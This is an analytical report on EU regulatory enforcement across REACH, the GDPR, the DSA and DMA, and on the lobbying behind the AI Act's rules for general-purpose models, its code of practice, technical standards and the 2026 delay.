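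From 2009 to 2024 ECHA checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of the total, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. The share was 34% for substances above 100 tonnes. In 2,603 inspections across Europe, national authorities found that a third of the substances in imported mixtures lacked a registration, according to Koester's *EU Inspections Reveal Widespread Non-Compliance in Imports*.

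### Why relying on company data limits the regulator

When ECHA finds a gap, it drafts a request, lets the company and national authorities comment, and sets a deadline for new tests, which can take years. It then evaluates the results. In 2025 it judged 70% of 241 replies sufficient and urged national authorities to act on the rest. ECHA cannot fine companies itself, and the substance normally stays on sale throughout.

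Companies can also replace a test with data on a similar chemical, or argue that the test is unnecessary. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) examined these cases in the second phase of the German project. The German chemical industry association (VCI, 2015) had already published a detailed response to the first phase. Companies have a good argument for avoiding new tests, since REACH allows them on vertebrate animals only as a last resort, so an undecided entry is not evidence of a breach. But the regulator has to work out whether the two chemicals really are similar, and the producer usually knows more about them.

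Other faults are harder to defend. In the first phase, companies had often tested a material other than the substance they had registered, or had not followed the appropriate test guidelines. This fits Hey and colleagues' warning that producers have a reason to play down risks, but it doesn't prove that companies did so deliberately. Carelessness or a wish to save money would leave the same gaps.

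Missing data also delay restrictions. If everyone met the deadlines in REACH, a restriction would take about two and a half years from the first announcement to adoption. The European Court of Auditors found that the average is five years, not counting any time an authority spent waiting for the data it needed to propose the restriction. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, says in its summary of the five-year report that the workload of ECHA's two committees is also growing.

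### The GDPR's home-authority rule

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads any cross-border case. An Austrian can complain about Facebook in Vienna, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the investigation because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. The DPC sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If the DPC rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote.

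Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok also have their main EU bases in Ireland, whose government depends heavily on tax from multinational companies. Critics have long called the DPC slow and lenient. The best evidence of leniency comes from cases in which the Board overruled it:

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
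| Facebook, legal basis for targeted advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In the Facebook advertising case, the DPC had also accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users could justify targeted advertising without consent. The Board rejected that argument and told the DPC to investigate Facebook's and Instagram's data use further. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order an investigation, and lost in January 2025.

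The DPC can reply that it has imposed most of the GDPR's large fines, including four of the five largest up to the end of 2025. The five were Meta's €1.2 billion, Amazon's €746 million (imposed by Luxembourg's authority), TikTok's €530 million for data transfers to China, Instagram's €405 million over children's data, and Meta's €390 million over advertising, which includes the €210 million in the table.

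By early 2026, Ireland's DPC had collected about €20 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed. Under Irish law, it can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and a company that appeals doesn't have to pay while the appeal is pending. The low figure is therefore evidence of slow litigation rather than of the DPC's unwillingness to collect.

The lenient drafts don't show that companies influenced the DPC either, because it may have read the law more narrowly than other authorities did. In 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of the DPC's three commissioners, and privacy groups objected. But the drafts were several years old by then, so her appointment can't explain them.

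In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. Authorities will normally have 15 months to finish an investigation, plus up to 12 more if the case is complex. Under a simpler procedure, they will have 12 months. The lead authority must also share its view of the main issues earlier, so that other countries can object before it has spent years on a draft. The rules apply from April 2027 and leave the home authority in charge.

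### The Commission's platform decisions

The Commission itself enforces the DMA, and the DSA's special duties for the largest platforms. This avoids the home-authority problem, but concentrates political pressure on one institution. These are its main decisions on breaches and commitments since 2025:

| Company and law | Subject | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
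| Apple, DMA | Limits on app developers' offers outside the App Store | March 2024 | June 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million |
| Meta, DMA | Choice between paying and accepting tracking | March 2024 | July 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million |
| X, DSA | Blue ticks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025 | €120 million |
| Temu, DSA | Assessment of risks from illegal products | October 2024 | July 2025 | May 2026 | €200 million |
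| Google, DMA | Search ranking and limits on app developers' offers | March 2024 | March 2025 | July 2026 | €890 million in two fines |
| Meta, DSA | Reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation | April 2024 | October 2025 | November 2026 | Binding commitments, no fine |

The DMA sets a 12-month target for non-compliance decisions, but the Apple and Meta cases took 13 months and the Google cases took 28. Google's fines came to about 0.25% of its parent company's annual revenue, below the DMA's maximum of 10%.

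The Temu case shows how a regulator can rely less on company information. Temu had assessed its own risks, much as chemical producers do under REACH, but relied on general information about online shopping, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had an independent organisation buy products on Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys posed safety risks. ECHA can't easily copy this method, because finding out whether a chemical causes cancer is much slower and more expensive than testing a charger.

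In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) sees a wider shift towards checking platforms' assessments against outside evidence. For example, the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary".

### Whether American threats changed decisions

The US government argues that the EU's digital laws discriminate against American companies, though the DMA's criteria for gatekeepers are size and market position, not nationality. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that in December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral, among others. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*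 (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026, the day after the Google fines, President Trump announced an investigation of the EU under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which can lead to tariffs.

Technology companies had asked for this kind of help. Google's leaked 2020 plan included getting support from Washington, and in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg publicly compared EU fines to a tariff and called on the US government to defend American companies. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs over many other subjects, so the companies didn't necessarily control what followed.

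The clearest sign that the threats affected the timing of enforcement is a competition case outside the DMA. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology when, according to press reports, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so his objection seems to have delayed it only briefly.

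The evidence on the 2026 decisions is more mixed. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites earlier reports that the Commission had held back because of how Trump might react. EU officials denied this. The article also cites reports that regulators wanted to give Google more time to propose solutions, which would explain the delay without American pressure.

Comparing the cases doesn't settle whether the Commission is more cautious towards American companies. After preliminary findings, it took about 10 months to decide on Temu, a Chinese-owned company, but 16 on Google and 17 on X. Yet it took only about 10 months to decide on Apple and Meta, and it fined them three weeks after Trump had announced sweeping tariffs. The small size of Google's fines is weak evidence of caution, because the DMA's duties had applied only since March 2024 and the Commission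 considers the length of a breach when setting fines.

The threats did lead to talks. In April 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, supports retaliation and complained after the Google decision that the EU's approach had not changed.

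The record since then partly supports ITIF's complaint. In November the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA. On 3 December it preliminarily found Meta in breach over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In November the US proposed new Section 301 tariffs on the EU and 13 other partners, but its stated reason was excess manufacturing capacity, according to EUalive's *U.S. proposes new Section 301 tariffs on EU and 13 other partners* (2026).

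American pressure probably delayed some decisions, but no public evidence shows that it made the Commission drop a case it was ready to decide. Evidence of cases that the Commission never opened would be much harder to find.

### Which causes operated where

| Cause | REACH | GDPR | DSA and DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few staff | Strong: authorities have checked only a minority of dossiers | Moderate: it explains delay better than leniency | Moderate |
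| Dependence on company information | Strong | Moderate: authorities can demand documents and test services | Strong under the DSA, less where the Commission runs its own tests |
| Litigation | Limited effect on most data gaps | Strong: it holds up nearly all the money | Growing |
| Political intervention | Little sign of it in dossier checks | Suspected, not shown | Probable effect on timing |

More staff would help most with REACH, where each extra check can uncover missing data. The DPC grew from about 30 employees in 2014 to about 250 a decade later, but the Board still had to overrule it after much of that growth. The Commission originally planned only 80 posts for the DMA, although the companies it regulates can far outspend it on lawyers and engineers.

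The DMA was partly meant to reduce litigation. The Commission opened a competition case against Google over search rankings in 2010 and fined it in 2017, and the Court of Justice rejected Google's final appeal in 2024. Under the DMA the Commission no longer has to prove that such conduct harms competition, because the law bans it in advance. But companies can still appeal, and Apple and Meta have challenged their fines. In September 2025 Meta and TikTok persuaded the EU's General Court to annul the decisions setting the fees they pay towards DSA supervision. The court objected to how the Commission had adopted its method of calculating the fees, and gave it up to a year to correct the mistake.

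### Where enforcement changed what companies did

Regulators got the fastest results when they acted against new products. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a DSA case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

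The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), despite its reputation, also moved quickly on AI training. In June 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts after the DPC asked it to wait. The DPC's intervention delayed the training by about a year and led Meta to give users more information and an easier way to object, but Meta went ahead in May 2025. In August 2024 the DPC took X to the Irish High Court, and X agreed to stop using certain posts by Europeans to train its chatbot Grok.

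Changes to established services have taken longer. Meta now has four months to let users report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram within two clicks, down from 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The case took 31 months, but a usable reporting tool may help users more than another fine under appeal would.

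Google began to change its search results before the Commission fined it. Kirkwood reports that Google removed its own flights unit from the results page. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes Google's proposals for free shopping, hotel and flight services as "substantial progress towards compliance". The long delay is easier to defend if Google used it to develop these changes.

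The changes in Google's app store are harder to attribute to the DMA, because they apply worldwide and Google had also lost an American lawsuit brought by Epic Games over its payment rules. From June 2026, the new terms let developers direct customers to offers elsewhere, but Google still charges 10% on recurring subscriptions bought that way.

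## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021–2024

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months after the DSA and DMA. The proposal regulated uses of AI, banning a few and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. It hardly covered general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. For almost three years, lawmakers and lobbyists argued over whether to impose duties on the developers of these models or only on the companies that apply them.

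### From the 2021 proposal to ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal said only that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that used them. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images. It expected a company building a high-risk product to get the information it needed from its suppliers.

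When Slovenia held the Council presidency in late 2021, its draft of the AI Act explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France, which held the presidency next, wrote a draft that set requirements for general-purpose systems, and national officials discussed it in May 2022, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports.

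On 6 December 2022 the Council of the EU agreed that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of high-risk products. Its *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) left the Commission to work out how in an implementing act, after a consultation and an impact assessment. This let governments put off an issue that increasingly divided them. It also let developers avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

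OpenAI had already argued against such duties in a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME later published. It said that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that Microsoft made the same argument to the Commission in March 2023, asking for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".

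OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position. Parliament was still working on its own, so it had time to react.

### Parliament's position and the companies' proposals

In March 2023 Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they could write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". On 14 June Parliament adopted a different approach, with separate duties for what it called foundation models. Developers would have to:

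- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law
- involve independent experts in this work
- document any risks they could not remove
- for models that generate content, disclose that the content came from AI, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the move away from the high-risk label to lobbying. Members of the European Parliament recorded 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, including 185 with companies and trade associations. The busiest month was March, when the rapporteurs made their proposal. The true number is probably higher, because the count relies on meeting titles that mention AI and the rule requiring all members to publish their meetings took effect only that November. But Voss's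 objection was a good reason to drop the label regardless of the lobbying. Parliament still imposed duties on every developer of a foundation model, which Microsoft had argued against.

Companies then turned to the Commission and national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several of their papers through freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. Meta sent governments its own 134-page version of the negotiators' four-column document. It put "Meta's suggestion" in place of the compromise wording and gave reasons for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles. A negotiator could copy an entry into the draft. Few citizen groups could afford to produce such a document, but its length doesn't show how much of it governments used.

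The large companies disagreed on some points. In its September recommendations, Microsoft (2023) objected that the Council's text would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in advance. It preferred Parliament's approach, but wanted to remove the requirement to involve independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. But Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training data.

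By October negotiators were considering a top tier of duties for the most capable models. On 13 October Microsoft sent governments a paper supporting rules for that tier only. The press reported the idea of a top tier four days later, which suggests that Microsoft had good sources inside the closed talks. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, comparing it to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

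### The case against rules for models

Industry's main argument was that risk depends on use. The same model can summarise recipes or rank job applicants, and the company applying it knows which and decides whether a person checks the results. The *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (September 2023), from 15 associations led by the technology trade group CCIA Europe, supported the Act's general aims but asked negotiators to regulate high-risk applications, not the underlying technology.

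This argument is strong for harms that depend on context, such as unfair hiring decisions. It is weaker for faults that arise in training, because a small firm that rents access to a model can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. It is weakest for deliberate misuse. Someone using a model to help build a weapon will not follow rules for companies that apply AI, so only the developer can build in safeguards.

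Critics also doubted that anyone could say which models were dangerous. Researchers had many benchmarks but no agreed way to infer a model's risk from its scores. Computing power is easier to measure, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that smaller models with better training data could already outperform larger ones, so any fixed threshold would become less useful over time. That is a good reason to let officials change the threshold, but not to leave models unregulated.

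The third objection was cost. An open letter signed by 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and a growing productivity gap with the United States. In *European startup and AI associations call for an AI Act*, start-up groups advised lawmakers not to add provisions for every AI application that attracted public attention. A Stanford study found that existing models largely failed to meet Parliament's requirements, so the costs of complying were real. But if developers don't test and document a model, each company that builds on it has to find out for itself what the model can do. A few large developers can do this work more cheaply than thousands of their customers.

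### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three-government paper

On 10 November 2023, France, Germany and other large countries asked negotiators to withdraw the planned rules for general-purpose models, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, said he would have put the chance of success at that moment at "maybe 0% or 10%" (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

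Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits and the results of safety tests. An AI governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could add them after another impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the codes. The three governments also rejected a separate tier for the most capable models.

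Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the three countries' opposition a U-turn. France had drafted rules for general-purpose systems only 18 months earlier. Investors had since put large sums into the developers Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and both companies had excellent access to their governments.

Mistral had 22 employees when Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) described its lobbying. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, was France's digital minister until 2022. As minister, he said "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he helped organise the 150-company letter. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues. He also sat on a government committee on AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

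Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the EU should regulate applications rather than models. The German government adopted the same position.

American companies had been making this argument since 2022, when it had not stopped France from drafting rules. The difference in 2023 was that France and Germany had companies of their own to protect. That supports the view that these "national champions" mattered, but it doesn't show that their lobbying did, because a government that wanted a domestic AI industry might have protected them without being asked. Italy also signed the paper, although it had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

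In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. People involved in the talks had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end, but Microsoft may have seen that others were making its case. The two companies' aims also differed. The previous October, Microsoft had supported rules for the most capable models, while the three governments, arguing on behalf of companies like Mistral, opposed such rules.

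### The December trilogue

The Commission drafted a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Spain, which held the Council presidency, then sent national ambassadors a draft on 28 November (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The draft required all developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them, and added duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumed that a model met the capabilities test if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and the market-reach test if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers could follow a code of practice to show that they complied.

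Before the ambassadors met on 1 December, Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support Spain's approach. Together they represented almost half of the EU's population, but they needed a fourth government to form a blocking minority. They also risked losing the whole Act, because little time was left before the European elections in June 2024.

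The last trilogue began on 6 December. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reported that after 22 hours the negotiators had agreed in principle on general-purpose models but were still divided over police use of AI. They resumed on 8 December and reached a deal that night. Negotiators may have traded concessions between the two subjects, but no public document shows this.

In closed talks, negotiators widened the top tier in Spain's draft by lowering its threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the computing power Spain had proposed. But they lightened the duties on models below that tier by requiring evaluations only for models with systemic risk, and they left the number of business users as one factor for the Commission to consider.

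### What developers must do

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. It came into force that August, with the rules for general-purpose models applying a year later. All developers of such models must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

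Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. This suited Mistral, which was releasing its models openly at the time.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack.

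A common estimate of training operations is 6 × the number of parameters (the values a model learns) × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold. The developer can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

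The law scholar Philipp Hacker considered the systemic-risk duties fairly comprehensive but the threshold too high. When negotiators reached the deal, Hacker (2023) knew of only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models above it. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* points out that the threshold was lower than the 10^26 operations at which a US executive order then required companies to report to the government.

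The final law compares with the main demands as follows:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Large technology companies | Civil society | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Binding for all foundation models | Codes of conduct and model cards | Mostly wanted rules only for high-risk uses | Binding, and broader than Parliament's | Binding for all general-purpose models |
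| Extra duties for some models | For models that generate content | No separate tier | Microsoft for a top tier, Google against | No single position | For models with systemic risk |
| Outside experts | Required | Not mentioned | Microsoft wanted to delete the requirement | Wanted external checks | Not required |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material | Not mentioned | Opposed copyright disclosure | Wanted disclosure | Summary of all training content |
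| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Microsoft preferred voluntary commitments | Wanted enforceable rules | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

France, Germany and Italy failed to keep binding duties, tiers and penalties out of the Act. They came closest to their aims with the code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, but the duties behind it are binding. Large companies got the requirement to use outside experts removed but failed to stop the requirement to disclose training data.

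Citizen groups lost the most on models below the threshold, whose developers don't have to assess risks to fundamental rights. These groups had wanted broader duties than Parliament did, and Amnesty International had urged the three governments not to give in to industry. Still, all developers have transparency duties, which is more than the home governments of Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been willing to accept in November. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore overstates industry's success when it writes that only "a set of transparency rules" remained for most models and that the two companies "tipped the scales".

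Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said that late improvements had made it "fine". So the companies could accept rules their governments had fought. A lobbyist told Dür and colleagues that businesses often ask for more than they need, and these companies may have done the same. But the extra duties did not yet apply to their models, so accepting the Act was little burden at first.

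### Two studies of how AI companies shape policy

The AI Act is a single case, so it can't show how often AI companies get their way. Two broader studies examine how these companies try to influence policy, and both use the term "regulatory capture". *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest.

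Researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Thirteen were with experts on the American side, three with people at EU organisations and one with a British expert. The researchers showed the experts a table of ways in which industry can influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and then coded the transcripts. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Agenda-setting here means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for example by presenting safety and innovation as opposites.

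Most experts worried about rules that were too weak, while only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. Two independently mentioned Cédric O's work for Mistral. An expert from an EU think tank described attempts to weaken the AI Act by raising the computing threshold and widening the open-source exemption.

The study is more useful for identifying methods than for ranking them. The sample was small and not random, the table may have prompted some answers, and no employees of general-purpose model developers took part. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when an outcome is against the public interest. Most of them did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues studied US policy and warn that their results may not apply elsewhere.

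In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including lobbying, officials moving to industry jobs, exaggerating what AI can do and disregarding existing laws. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from their own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around AI summits, the first of which also covered the AI Act trilogues. They found 249 instances, averaging about 3.2 per article in their own collection and 2.3 in the Reuters sample. The most common justification for industry's position, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

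Two people coded each article. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended on where the articles came from, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The total of 249 instances is therefore not an estimate of how common these practices are. Many of the instances, such as breaches of copyright law, are not lobbying. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent or causes of capture.

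Neither study can show how often lobbying fails, because neither started from a list of demands and recorded what happened to each one. A news story about a company lobbying against a rule counts as an instance whether or not the rule passes. A story about the three-government paper would have counted in November 2023, even though the paper's main demands failed a few weeks later. Attempts that nobody reported would not have counted. Experts can also call advocacy important without knowing how many requests officials turned down.

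Dür and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the losers as well as the winners. A researcher could do the same for one company by checking each suggestion in Meta's table against the final Act and recording which were adopted and which were rejected. This would measure Meta's success rather than its influence, because other companies and governments asked for some of the same changes.

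## The AI code of practice, technical standards and the 2026 amendments

Negotiators left much of the AI Act's detail to a code of practice, which would explain how developers of general-purpose models could meet their duties, and to technical standards, which would do the same for high-risk systems. Companies could therefore keep shaping the rules after the final vote. The standards came late, which also gave companies an argument for postponing the law, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months.

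### Who wrote the code of practice

The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, started the drafting in September 2024. It appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the working groups and write the text. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, public bodies and citizen groups took part.

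Model developers had better access than the other participants. The chairs held separate workshops with them, while most citizen groups were limited to written comments and a few minutes in large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had privileged access. The unequal treatment had a basis in the AI Act, which lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code but allows civil society and academics only to "support the process".

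Developers were also worth listening to because they know which tests they can run on a model before release. Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, warns that officials increasingly depend on a handful of companies for the knowledge they need to regulate them, because only those companies can afford to build the largest models and university research struggles to compete with theirs. She calls this "epistemic capture". The argument is somewhat weaker for the code than for REACH, because the chairs were specialists who could judge what developers told them, although they couldn't test unreleased models themselves.

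### What changed between the drafts

The chairs published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The code missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025. The AI Office then promised a final version "by August", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August*. The code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

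The list of risks that developers had to assess became shorter. The first draft named six:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- the use of AI to automate AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- large-scale discrimination.

By the third draft, developers had to assess only the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a list of optional risks. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and the final code partly reversed the change. Developers must still assess the same four risks, but they must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and the effect of this added duty depends on how thoroughly each developer looks.

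Companies had wanted a narrow list, so this was a partial success for them. The chairs also had a legal reason to shorten it. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a much weaker model can discriminate just as much.

The provisions on outside evaluation, by contrast, became stricter during drafting. The first draft asked developers to let independent experts assess their models where appropriate. The final code requires developers to have outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, unless it is similar to a model they have already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. These exceptions could prove wide, since many new models are modest updates of old ones. Even so, the code brought back, in voluntary form, a requirement that large companies had wanted out of the Act in 2023.

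### Who signed

By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

Companies had reasons to sign even a code they disliked, so the large number of signatures may not mean that they got the code they wanted. Several of the largest signatories had already published safety policies that covered some of the same ground, so signing required less new work from them than from a company with no such policy. The AI Office could also be expected to ask more questions of a developer that had not signed.

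### How the standards bodies work

High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Act states these in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to say what a company actually has to do. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The process has five steps:

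1. The Commission requests a standard and sets a deadline.
2. The national bodies send experts to a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, whose working groups write a draft.
3. The national bodies collect comments, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The national bodies vote, with more weight for larger countries.
5. The Commission checks the standard and publishes a reference to it, which gives the standard its legal effect.

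Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 in early 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. American companies take part through their European offices. European federations of consumer groups and trade unions can join the discussions but cannot vote. The count doesn't show whose wording ended up in a standard, and the standards bodies don't normally publish the drafts that would show this.

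### Late standards as an argument for delay

The Commission wanted the AI standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to 31 August. Ruschemeier reports that CEN and CENELEC missed that date too. She objects that private organisations were holding up a law that elected politicians had passed, and that the AI industry gained extra time without any duties.

Nobody has shown that companies slowed the work on purpose. The committee decides by consensus, and AI has few settled testing methods. Many companies also wanted the standards, because without them they would have to guess what the law required. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that the small-business association SMEunited asked for the rules to apply only once standards and practical guidance were available.

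Whatever its cause, the delay suited companies that wanted more time. Public bodies were partly to blame. Governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission could have written its own technical specifications, which the Act allows when standards don't arrive.

### The calls to stop the clock

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted to postpone the rules on high-risk systems and those on general-purpose models, which were about to apply. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause.

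That September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness was the basis for much of the Commission's programme, said the EU should suspend the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks. Gabriele Mazzini, the official who had led the drafting of the Act, wanted to stop the whole Act and then undo or substantially change it. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which reports both statements, said any such change was unlikely. It argued that EU officials have little money to spend and so build their careers on passing laws, and that the people who wrote the Act would have to admit a mistake.

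The Commission proposed a delay about two months later, on 19 November, which suggests that the EU can revise its own laws. But the proposal followed Draghi's narrower request and left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

The Commission received 513 replies to a call for evidence before making the proposal. Niestadt reports that several business representatives asked for a new timetable, while citizens and non-governmental organisations disputed the need for one. Small firms mostly wanted guidance and simpler compliance, not changes to the law.

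The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) came without an impact assessment. The Commission said the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. This is hard to accept for the delay, since the Commission could have chosen a fixed date, a date tied to the standards or no delay. Parliament and the Council later replaced the Commission's choice.

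The Commission estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year. According to Niestadt, more than half of this (€222.75 million) would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. The new timetable would save between €68 million and €204 million.

### From the proposal to the final law

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March. Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. The main changes can be read from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act:

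| | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | Delayed: after standards or other tools are ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Delayed: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
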